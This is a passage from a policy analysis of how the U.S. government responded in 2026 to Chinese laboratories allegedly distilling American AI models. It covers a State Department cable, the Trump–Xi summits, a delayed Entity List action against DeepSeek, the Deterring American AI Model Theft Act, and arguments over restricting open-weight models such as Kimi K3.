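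| Develop best practices with industry | The agencies made three recommendations, one of them risky for honest customers. No joint standard has appeared. | Partly kept |
| "Explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable | Officials accused companies by name and threatened sanctions. Nobody has faced a penalty for distillation. | Kept as worded, but without any penalty |

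## The State Department cable and the Trump–Xi summits

On 24 April, the day after Kratsios issued his memo, the State Department sent a cable about distillation to American embassies and consulates worldwide. Satter (2026) revealed it for Reuters the same day. Trump was due in Beijing three weeks later. For the rest of the year, the administration kept accusing Chinese companies while preparing for a series of meetings with Xi.

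### What diplomats were to say

The department told its diplomats to speak to foreign officials about "adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models". It said the purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach by the U.S. government". Satter reported no specific request, so the department seems to have been preparing other governments for requests it might make later.

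Kratsios had not publicly named any companies, but in the cable the department mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three that Anthropic had accused in February. The department borrowed heavily from the memo for the rest of the cable, including nearly all of the sentence about comparable performance on "select benchmarks".

The cable may have changed one phrase from the memo. Kratsios wrote that distillation campaigns "allow those actors to deliberately strip security protocols". In Satter's account of the cable, the campaigns "deliberately strip" the protocols. If the department dropped the word "allow", American diplomats were presenting a possibility as something that had happened. But the quotation begins at "deliberately", so Satter may simply have left out the words before it.

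The department wrote that it had sent "a separate demarche request and message" to Beijing "for raising with China". A demarche is a formal message that diplomats deliver to another government. The wording describes an instruction to American diplomats in Beijing and doesn't show that they had delivered anything. Just Security went slightly further, writing that the department had reportedly sent Beijing a formal message. Neither government appears to have published the message or any reply.

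### What such a cable can achieve

A cable does not oblige any foreign government to act. At best, it persuades one to take steps such as keeping officials off a suspect model or investigating the resellers that carry Chinese requests to Claude. Just Security argued that Washington can't break up those networks outside China without help from allies and partners. The posts in Singapore and Hong Kong mattered more than most because many transfer stations operate there. But a warning about the risks of using distilled models does little to stop resellers. American diplomats would also need to give local authorities server addresses and payment records and ask them to act.

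The warning was also not very persuasive, because a ministry with a small budget might see "perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost" as a reason to use distilled models. The claim about missing safeguards gives other countries a better reason to worry, though a model can lack safeguards whether or not its developer distilled it.

Since the cable, no government appears to have restricted a Chinese model because of distillation, though some may have acted on the American warning privately or tightened an existing ban without giving the reason. Many Western and some Asian governments had already banned their institutions and officials from using DeepSeek, but Satter noted that they cited data privacy, a concern that would apply even if DeepSeek had never prompted Claude. Despite the bans, DeepSeek's models still rank among the most used on international platforms for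 open-source models.

Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. The cable evidently didn't deter those countries, though they may have wanted money or computing power more than any particular model. Fudan University's analysts described the cable as Washington extending a domestic policy agenda into diplomacy, which is fair, since most of the harm the State Department described was to American companies.

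### The Beijing summit

Few people expected Trump to confront Xi over distillation in May. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told NPR (2026) that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before the visit. Axios expected Trump to press for economic concessions.

Two American officials said that Trump would put AI at the forefront of the talks but that substantive commitments were unlikely, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model that could find many serious software flaws, and had excluded China from early access. Both governments had reason to want a channel for discussing AI emergencies. China had proposed a regular dialogue led by Bessent and a vice finance minister, Liao Min, though neither of their ministries specialises in AI.

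Kratsios travelled to Beijing with Trump's delegation three weeks after signing his memo. No public account appears to show that either man raised distillation there. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips, as reported in The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Asked which guardrails, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides hadn't discussed export controls on chips, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Both statements could be true if Trump and Xi discussed sales of the H200, which Trump had already said he would allow, but not the controls themselves.

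The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in purchases of farm products, Chinese promises on rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment. It doesn't mention AI. The Board of Trade covers "non-sensitive goods", which presumably excludes frontier models and the chips that run them.

The Chinese accounts also leave AI out. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) covers trade, Taiwan, Ukraine and the Middle East. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), on the next day's conversation, includes details as minor as the ancient trees and roses in the leaders' compound. Yet on 19 May the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had held "constructive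 exchanges" on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Both governments therefore left AI out of their main accounts even though the leaders discussed it, so the absence of distillation from those accounts is weak evidence that nobody mentioned it.

The planned dialogue was poorly suited to the American complaint about distillation. Bessent said its aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which normally means terrorists and criminals (aisafetychina, 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Distillation could still come up, because a company that copies an American model's hacking skills and publishes the resulting model gives criminals access to those skills. Chinese experts seem to have expected that sort of argument. Cai Cuihong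 of Fudan University wrote during the summit that AI security shouldn't become an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and other civilian technology as security threats.

Trump said he had also raised cyberattacks with Xi, who responded by talking about American attacks on China. "You know, what they do, we do too," Trump told reporters. CSIS called this a notable concession, since American intelligence agencies describe China as the most active cyber threat to the United States. Xi could have responded to a complaint about distillation in the same way, because Chinese officials already argue that American developers train on Chinese models.

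### The DeepSeek listing that Commerce held back

A month after the summit, Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (18 June 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that an interdepartmental committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, the year before the memo. They said the committee had also approved the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the Commerce Department had never published the additions. According to one of the two and other people, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. Commerce didn't directly answer questions about the delay, but said it uses many enforcement tools every day.

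In 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to evade export controls by getting advanced American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. These reported grounds for concern were separate from distillation.

The dates are further evidence that DeepSeek's absence from the list was not a decision by Washington to forgive distillation. The committee approved the listing before Anthropic accused DeepSeek in February 2026 and before Kratsios wrote his memo. Distillation could still have come up, since committee members may have known of OpenAI's suspicions from January 2025.

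Besides DeepSeek, the listings awaiting publication included companies that had allegedly supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. A third person said officials had also identified dozens of companies for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. If Commerce wouldn't list companies like these, it isn't surprising that it didn't list a distiller.

The sources are anonymous, but the Entity List is public, so anyone can check that the additions stopped. Koren and Spicher (2026) found in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that Commerce made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but made none from October 2025 to 26 June 2026. At the earlier pace, it would have made about seven rounds in those eight months.

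Reuters' sources connect the pause to the truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Commerce had just extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. This affected an estimated 20,000 companies in China, and Beijing had retaliated. After the truce, Commerce paused export-control actions affecting China and suspended the ownership rule for a year. The public record therefore supports the sources' explanation, although it can't show what Kessler was thinking.

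### Talks in Chengdu and a threat from Washington

In July, American and Chinese officials met in Chengdu, China. The Americans warned about intellectual property theft. The Chinese defended distillation as a technique but were open to acting on theft.

This answer was more promising than anything Beijing had said in public, but it may have been a small concession. American law doesn't clearly treat distillation as theft, so China could promise to punish theft without punishing anyone for distillation. The two governments would have had to agree on which conduct counts as theft. They might have done better to avoid the word, since China could promise to act against resellers that use stolen payment cards or fake identities without admitting anything about how its companies train their models.

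Bessent made a similar distinction on 22 July, when he threatened penalties for distillation that crosses "into IP theft". Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026) called this a sharper version of an earlier warning. But Bessent also handled much of the economic relationship with China. By 30 July he had held a call with Chinese officials to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington, and his written statement in Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) emphasised rare earths and farm products.

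China was applying pressure too. A person familiar with the talks complained to Axios that Beijing had adopted measures over several months to "deter lawful U.S. national security actions". On 27 July China's commerce ministry had warned that it would respond to sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Bessent had to consider how penalizing Moonshot might affect American supplies of rare earths, which car and weapons makers need.

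### Washington in September

Before Xi's visit, distillation seemed likely to be discussed seriously. Asia Times expected intellectual property protection and the risks of advanced AI to be near the top of the agenda for 24 September. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the race.

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on 8 September, 16 days before the summit. Bessent was due to hold AI security talks with Chinese officials that month. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* (2026) says this "probably explains the timing". That is plausible, but the agencies could have had an ordinary reason to publish then. The advisory covers Moonshot's alleged use of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, so they can't have finished it before the summer.

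The summit produced little on technology. Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, described three days that showed off personal diplomacy "rather than big breakthroughs" in economic relations. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

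The talks produced slightly more than Greer had suggested. On 26 September the two governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The channel could help if an AI system attacked a Chinese bank and Beijing needed to know whether Washington had ordered the attack. It would be much less useful against distillation, a deliberate commercial practice that continues for months.

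The promised AI dialogue had also moved slowly. Bessent had said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), they were launched at the September meeting, about four months later. Mills, however, wrote that the leaders had agreed to "continue" a dialogue, perhaps counting earlier contacts such as those in Chengdu. ChinaFile listed technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

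Bessent said the two sides had extended their trade truce, due to expire in November, by only two months. According to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), this pushed technology restrictions into the next round of negotiations, along with tariffs and rare earths. Until January 2027, both governments therefore had something to lose from a new dispute.

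### Shenzhen in November

China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November. Trump and Xi had promised in May to support each other in hosting that meeting and the G20 summit, which the United States was due to hold later in the year. Neither government appears to have announced an agreement on distillation at the Shenzhen meeting.

The more important event that week was in Washington, where on 16 November Commerce issued its rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. The timing suggests that officials were not concerned only with keeping the summit friendly. But the rule puts its licensing duties on chip suppliers and names no Chinese developer, so Beijing may have found it easier to tolerate than sanctions on Moonshot or Alibaba.

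### Leverage or restraint

Washington may have made the year's accusations to gain something in negotiations. Officials may instead have believed the accusations and wanted to act on them, but the summits repeatedly made that difficult.

| Date in 2026 | What Washington did | Next leaders' meeting | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 April | Issued the memo and the cable | Beijing, about three weeks later | No public sign that Trump raised distillation |
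| 22 July | Accused Moonshot and threatened sanctions | Washington, about nine weeks later | No penalty |
| 8 September | Named six companies in the advisory | Washington, 16 days later | An AI incident channel and a short trade extension, but no penalty |
| 16 November | Restricted Chinese use of chips abroad | Shenzhen, the same week | The rule took effect, but it wasn't a response to distillation |

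Two of the first three accusations came in the month before a leaders' meeting, as would be expected if they were leverage, but meetings were so frequent that this could easily have been chance. Between the memo and the Shenzhen summit, roughly two in five days fell within a month before a leaders' meeting. Three dates picked at random would include at least two such days about a third of the time.

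To use its leverage, Washington would also need to offer terms, and Just Security described a possible deal. The Chinese laboratories would end their campaigns, abandon their fraudulent accounts and make commitments that Washington could verify, and the administration could then choose not to escalate. China hasn't announced any such commitment. American officials don't appear to have publicly offered Beijing such a deal, but they could have done so privately, perhaps in Chengdu, where the Chinese side's openness on theft is the best evidence of real bargaining.

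The threat has also lost credibility with each meeting that passed without a penalty. By September Washington had named the companies it might punish, but DeepSeek and Moonshot could see that Commerce hadn't published listings it had approved a year earlier. The American companies also disagree about how much a deal would be worth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that distillation was "not in my top ten list of worries", as Gizmodo noted, whereas Anthropic has given up revenue to stop it.

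Washington was also lenient on other matters, as we would expect if the summits were holding penalties back. Besides freezing the Entity List, the administration in December 2025 paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. CSIS reports that officials feared sanctions would damage the trade deal. The case for sanctions over Salt Typhoon was in some ways stronger than the case against the distillers, because American officials blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state.

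Restraint also explains why the accusations continued. Officials can easily publish an advisory without breaking the truce, whereas sanctions might lead China to retaliate over rare earths. The November rule shows that this restraint had limits. Washington may also have held back penalties because the legal case is uncertain and sanctions would burden American cloud companies.

The public evidence better supports the view that Washington withheld penalties to protect the summits than the view that it was saving them as leverage. Both could be true, since officials who delay a penalty for the sake of a summit can still seek something in return. If the trade truce lapses in January and Commerce soon lists DeepSeek or Moonshot, that would strongly suggest diplomacy had been the obstacle. If Washington instead drops the threat of penalties in return for a Chinese promise about fraudulent accounts,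 the threat would look more like a bargaining chip.

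## Bills in Congress

Congress was considering a bill on distillation before the White House issued its memo. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) on 15 April. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, co-sponsored it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April, the day before the memo, according to IAPS. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have reached a vote in the full House or the Senate.

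In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, Huizenga called model extraction attacks "the latest frontier" of Chinese economic coercion and intellectual property theft. The word "theft" appears only in the bill's title. The operative text is about "model extraction attacks", which the government could punish without showing that anyone owned the models' answers, so the bill avoids most of the legal difficulties with calling distillation theft.

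### From enactment to a possible sanction

The bill would first give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which "entities of concern" have carried out extraction attacks, and which are "fraudulent account network providers", the bill's term for foreign sellers of access to people in barred countries. Huizenga's original text gave most of this work to the State Department, but the committee moved it to Commerce. Commerce has more relevant expertise because it runs the Entity List, but it also reportedly held off on adding DeepSeek to that list to avoid upsetting Beijing.

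Commerce would have to estimate the number of attempted attacks over two years, compare ways of detecting them and assess the economic and security damage. It would also have to identify any government agencies that had given the attackers material help, which could produce better evidence on Beijing's role than the agencies' "likely" awareness. Just Security expects the findings to cover how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which would be valuable, but the bill doesn't explicitly require it.

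The table shows what would happen if Trump signed the bill on 1 January 2027.

| Step | Deadline | Date in this example | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce completes its assessment | 180 days | 30 June 2027 | Yes |
| Commerce reports to Congress, with yearly updates for three years | 210 days | 30 July 2027 | Yes |
| Commerce publishes advice on detecting and preventing attacks | 210 days | 30 July 2027 | Yes |
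| A committee of several departments votes on Entity List additions | 210 days | 30 July 2027 | The vote is, but the committee can vote no |
| Commerce publishes a list of attackers | None | After it identifies them | Yes |
| Commerce opens a confidential channel for companies to report attacks | None | Not fixed | Yes, but companies choose whether to use it |
| The president imposes sanctions under IEEPA | None | After Commerce identifies the attackers | No |

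Moonshot would probably appear in the assessment, since three American agencies have already accused it. The public list is narrower because it covers only attacks "in the past year", which would begin on 30 June 2026 if counted back from 30 June 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, so only the last two weeks or so of its alleged campaign to build K3 with Claude Fable 5 would count. Its reported switch to Google's and Meta's models later in the year would be stronger grounds for listing it, if officials could confirm the switch and show that the two companies had forbidden such use.

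According to the dates in the September advisory, the campaigns by DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun had all ended by early 2026, so these four companies would not be on the list unless officials found newer attacks.

The requirement to hold an Entity List vote is even narrower. According to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the committee must vote on a company only if that company carries out or facilitates attacks after Commerce has completed its assessment. If Commerce took the full 180 days, officials would have 30 days to detect a new attack, trace it to Moonshot and hold the vote. If Moonshot had stopped before the assessment was complete, the bill wouldn't require a vote on it. Just Security and IAPS described the vote without mentioning this limit.

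The limit may be deliberate, since it gives a laboratory a last chance to stop. But it fits badly with the sanctions clause, which also covers attacks that Commerce finds in its original assessment. Moonshot could therefore avoid a required vote on adding it to the Entity List, the milder penalty, and still face sanctions. Commerce could still use its existing powers to list Moonshot for past conduct.

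The president could then impose the IEEPA sanctions on Moonshot or do nothing. The only fairly certain consequence for Moonshot by August would be a listing on a Commerce Department website.

### Discretion and compulsion

The bill requires officials to investigate and name distillers but does not require them to punish anyone. Just Security defends this design, as it defended the memo's vagueness about penalties, because it leaves the president room to bargain. Automatic sanctions would remove that room and give a laboratory already caught less reason to stop.

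The argument for making penalties mandatory is that a president who can withhold them in exchange for better conduct on distillation can also withhold them for trade concessions on soybeans or rare earths. The administration's reluctance to penalise anyone before the 2026 summits makes this a serious concern.

The required vote wouldn't solve this problem, because H.R. 8283 sets no deadline for Commerce to publish the result, so the outcome could make no difference to the company. DeepSeek reportedly lost a similar vote in 2025 but never appeared on the list.

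Congress could instead require the president to impose sanctions unless he signs a waiver and explains it. He could still make a deal with Beijing, but he would have to do so openly. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act already takes this approach to significant trade-secret theft, and IAPS's proposal to treat distillers as trade-secret thieves would bring them under that law. This would make sanctions somewhat harder for the president to avoid, but the proposal assumes that distillation takes a trade secret, which is an open question.

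Mandatory publication has some value on its own. Just Security argues that Congress could use the list and its annual updates to track whether penalties follow. The government mostly keeps secret the evidence behind ordinary Entity List additions and sanctions, so even a limited public report would make it easier to hold officials accountable.

### What the bill misses

The bill defines an account network provider as any foreign entity that knowingly gives people in barred places access to a closed model. A seller in Hong Kong who supplies Claude accounts only to university students would fit this definition even if none of the students distilled a model. The bill protects services that disguise a user's location so that people in China can reach the internet "for purposes of freedom of expression", but this protection does not cover selling accounts.

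An independent reseller in Singapore could escape the sanctions, however, because the president can sanction only "entities of concern", and a Singaporean who only sold the accounts might not be one. This gap is significant because Singapore is one of the main hubs for transfer stations. The committee could still consider the reseller for the Entity List if the accounts helped someone carry out a new attack. The public list of attackers also leaves out resellers that didn't conduct or direct an attack.

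The bill would let companies report attacks to Commerce in confidence, but it wouldn't require Commerce to share any information with them. Just Security presumes that the two sides would share information with each other in practice. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), described the bill as requiring Commerce to share information on threats with model owners. Neither the text as introduced nor the version Huizenga reoffered in June contains that requirement.

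IAPS found two more problems with the reporting channel. The bill doesn't expressly allow Commerce to pass companies' reports to other agencies, which may need them to decide on sanctions. It also doesn't resolve the antitrust and privacy doubts that discourage Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from comparing records. IAPS proposed that Commerce study those barriers as part of its assessment, while Just Security wanted Congress to add a legal protection to the bill. The legal protection would help sooner, but Congress would have to write it narrowly so that the companies couldn't use security as an excuse to limit competition.

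### Objections from business and researchers

Industry groups have complained about the compliance burden on cloud companies, according to Just Security. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that companies' losses would fall well below $214 million a year, the threshold for a major federal mandate on business, because the bill would affect few people or entities. It also estimated that the government's work would take the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031.

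These estimates don't fully address the complaint. CBO measured the burden as lost income or profit, but a cloud company may have to screen all its customers to find one sanctioned laboratory. CBO also published its estimate in May, more than three months before the agencies named six companies, including Alibaba. Blocking all dealings with a company as large as Alibaba would affect far more American businesses than sanctions on a start-up.

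Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but considers its definition too broad. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) argues that federal sanctions shouldn't depend on a private company's terms of service, which vary between providers and change often. She would limit the offence to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This would barely weaken the government's case against the Chinese laboratories, which are accused of both, and it would protect a European researcher who opened an account honestly but broke a rule against training on the model's answers.

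Maldonado also wants legal protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. The bill covers only closed models, but she worries that political pressure could extend it later.

Her objection about evidence seems even more important. She expects Commerce to rely heavily on what AI companies tell it, so she proposes that the department publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list. The bill instead lets American model owners veto the release of any confidential information they supply. A laboratory could be publicly accused by a competitor without seeing the records behind the accusation, and the bill gives it no procedure to challenge its listing. A published summary would at least let outsiders catch errors like the impossible release dates in the September advisory.

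She also asks the government to explain how its own training practices fit the standard. The Pentagon wants to buy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of relevant military requests. Such refusals could tempt the Pentagon to use training to get around another company's restrictions on a model. She accepts that doing this with a licensed model is different from opening false accounts, and wants Congress to say so explicitly.

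The sponsors' best answers to the charge of overreach are two features of the bill. Congress would declare training with the owner's permission a "legitimate research method" and exclude it from the definition of an attack. The sanctions would also be discretionary, as Huizenga stressed, according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. Neither answer addresses Maldonado's complaint, because the owner would still decide what counts as permission, and officials would have to list any company they had identified as a recent attacker.

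FDD Action (2026), which endorsed the bill in June, argued that it would close a loophole that lets China avoid chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. Distillation does save computing power, but the bill would close the loophole only if it reduced Chinese laboratories' access to those models. Only the bill's optional sanctions would cut a laboratory off from American APIs, and the president might never impose them.

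### The China committee and the other bills

The House China committee can investigate but can't send legislation to the House floor, so Moolenaar needed the Foreign Affairs Committee to take up the bill. The China committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" the day after Huizenga introduced the bill, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The committee had already concluded in an April 2025 report that DeepSeek very probably used unlawful distillation. The public evidence didn't justify that much confidence about either what DeepSeek had done or whether it was unlawful. The committee has since asked for an assessment of whether existing criminal laws apply, which suggests it doesn't consider the legal question settled.

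The Edge Singapore reported that the Foreign Affairs Committee scheduled H.R. 8283 alongside more than a dozen other export-control measures aimed at China. For laboratories that rent computing power abroad, the most important related proposal is the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate the remote use of controlled chips directly. The House had already passed it, but the Senate doesn't appear to have done so. Commerce's November rule covers much of the same activity, but a later administration could withdraw a rule more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

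In October, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. The bill could improve on H.R. 8283 if NIST included deception in its definition, though the standards would carry no penalty.

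Harrigan told Johnson that rivals could stay six to 12 months behind the United States and copy its models for "5 to 10% of the spend". That would be 10 to 20 times less, a bigger saving than Epoch AI's rough estimate for computing power alone. Harrigan could still be right about total spending, since developers have other expenses, but he would need other evidence.

### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so sponsors often try to attach proposals that might not pass alone. In June, Huizenga tried to add H.R. 8283 to the 2027 version, H.R. 8800. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) kept the main provisions and the change from State to Commerce.

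The Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the House floor, probably didn't allow a vote on Huizenga's distillation proposal. Of the 320 amendments it selected, the one listed under his name in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concerns sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. The House adopted a proposal by Harrigan for the Pentagon's AI office to prioritize tracking China's AI capabilities, but it creates no penalty for distillation.

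The House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a motion to limit debate on taking up the Senate's version, S. 4784, got 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed. The House had tied its version to a disputed bill on voter eligibility, which could make a compromise harder.

As of mid-October, the Senate seems not to have passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise between the chambers. Negotiators sometimes add provisions that neither chamber passed, so they could still include H.R. 8283 in a final agreement, but there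 is no public sign that they have.

The Senate also doesn't appear to have advanced a companion to H.R. 8283. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the House bill. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

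## Distillation as a reason to restrict open-weight models

The bills in Congress would protect closed American models from distillation, but by July 2026 much of the argument in Washington was about Chinese models that Americans were already using. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.AI all publish the parameters of important models, so anyone who downloads one also gets whatever its developer took from Claude. Anthropic had warned in February that distillation becomes more dangerous when the developer publishes the resulting model.

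Releasing a distilled model's weights also makes further copying easier, because anyone who downloads the model can query it without limit and see the full probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. For the skills it has learned, the released copy can therefore be more useful for distillation than the original. Other Chinese laboratories, and American ones, can benefit this way without opening proxy accounts.

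### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once, according to SmarterX, a company that produces an AI podcast. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot priced it well below competing premium American models. Within three days, Moonshot had run short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions (Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

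Chris McGuire, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, called K3 the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one. Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American models, but McGuire pointed out that American and British government testers had put it about six months behind in hacking. According to Brookings, K3 still alarmed people in Washington and Silicon Valley because they had thought the gap was much larger, and because cheap Chinese models were gaining users just as AI costs were rising sharply.

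Moonshot posted K3's parameters on 27 July, 11 days after K3's release. Until then, Washington might have kept many Americans from using K3 by blocking Moonshot's own service. During those 11 days, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, but the administration took no action. Penalizing Moonshot now can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Talk of a ban

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had tried in 2025 to discourage or block Chinese open models. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List and had circulated draft rules based on its powers over technology supply chains. The NSA and the White House cyber office had considered a public warning. The White House had also considered an executive order that would let American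 companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four plans. Some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and K3 was reviving the idea. The account relies on anonymous sources, and a White House official called reports of a coming ban "baseless speculation", according to SmarterX.

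Two days later, Kratsios publicly repeated the memo's distinction between legitimate and covert distillation, and stopped well short of proposing a ban. Axios saw his position as a way to act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open-weight models. But the position is hard to apply to K3, because Kratsios considers the model a product of theft and American developers use it as an ordinary open model.

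### Who wanted what

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so they would gain customers if cheap rivals disappeared. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, and that he hadn't discussed a ban with the administration.

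Critics of the closed laboratories were convinced that the laboratories wanted the government to restrict open models. Sacks, who invests in AI and advises Trump, wrote that the laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies proposed banning open models. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, thought the laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they feared the competition.

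According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. Nvidia sells chips that run all kinds of models, so it profits when free models bring in new users. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir also objected to a federal contract clause that might have excluded open-source AI. Microsoft rents out computers that run open models, and Palantir builds government software that can use them.

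Start-ups had the most immediate interest in keeping open-weight models available. Nearly 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, formed the Little Tech Association to argue against a ban. They wrote to officials that restricting the models "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken American start-ups (The Week's *AI: China's 'open-weight' models might be the future*). One founder told Politico that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die". Suhail Doshi, who founded an AI infrastructure company, predicted, "We're all going to have to spend money on Anthropic."

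Researchers and policy analysts generally had less money at stake. Fedasiuk argued that the United States should sanction laboratories for industrial-scale fraud, not for distillation itself. Just Security published an argument for testing Chinese models and limiting them in critical uses, on the grounds that "a rush to ban the models is bound to fail".

### The argument for restriction

Someone who wants to restrict K3 because of distillation needs three premises:

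1. K3 contains abilities that Moonshot obtained illicitly from an American model.
2. The spread of K3 harms American companies or American security.
3. A restriction would reduce that harm.

The evidence for the first premise is incomplete. In July, Bessent said the government was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, and another model trained on enough watermarked text can inherit it. Outsiders could test K3 for one because Moonshot has published the model. But the government doesn't appear to have released a test, and Bessent may have meant something looser, such as a Chinese model calling itself Claude. Even a real watermark wouldn't show whether Moonshot got the text through false accounts or from the public web.

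Distillation may also account for only a small part of K3. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of K3's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources. Fedasiuk expected that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Supporters of a ban could reply that even a small illicit gain taints the product. But nobody knows how to take out whatever K3 learned from Claude and leave the rest, so a ban would remove Moonshot's own work along with anything it took.

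The second premise covers two kinds of harm. Commercially, K3 takes business from OpenAI and Anthropic but lowers costs for the American companies that build on it, and nobody has published a convincing estimate of the net effect. Fedasiuk wrote that Chinese open-source models account for most of the world's AI workloads, while Sacks described the leading closed laboratories as a duopoly in revenue. Both could be right, since a cheap model can process a lot of text without earning much. If so, revenue from closed models would be a poor guide to how many Americans a restriction would affect.

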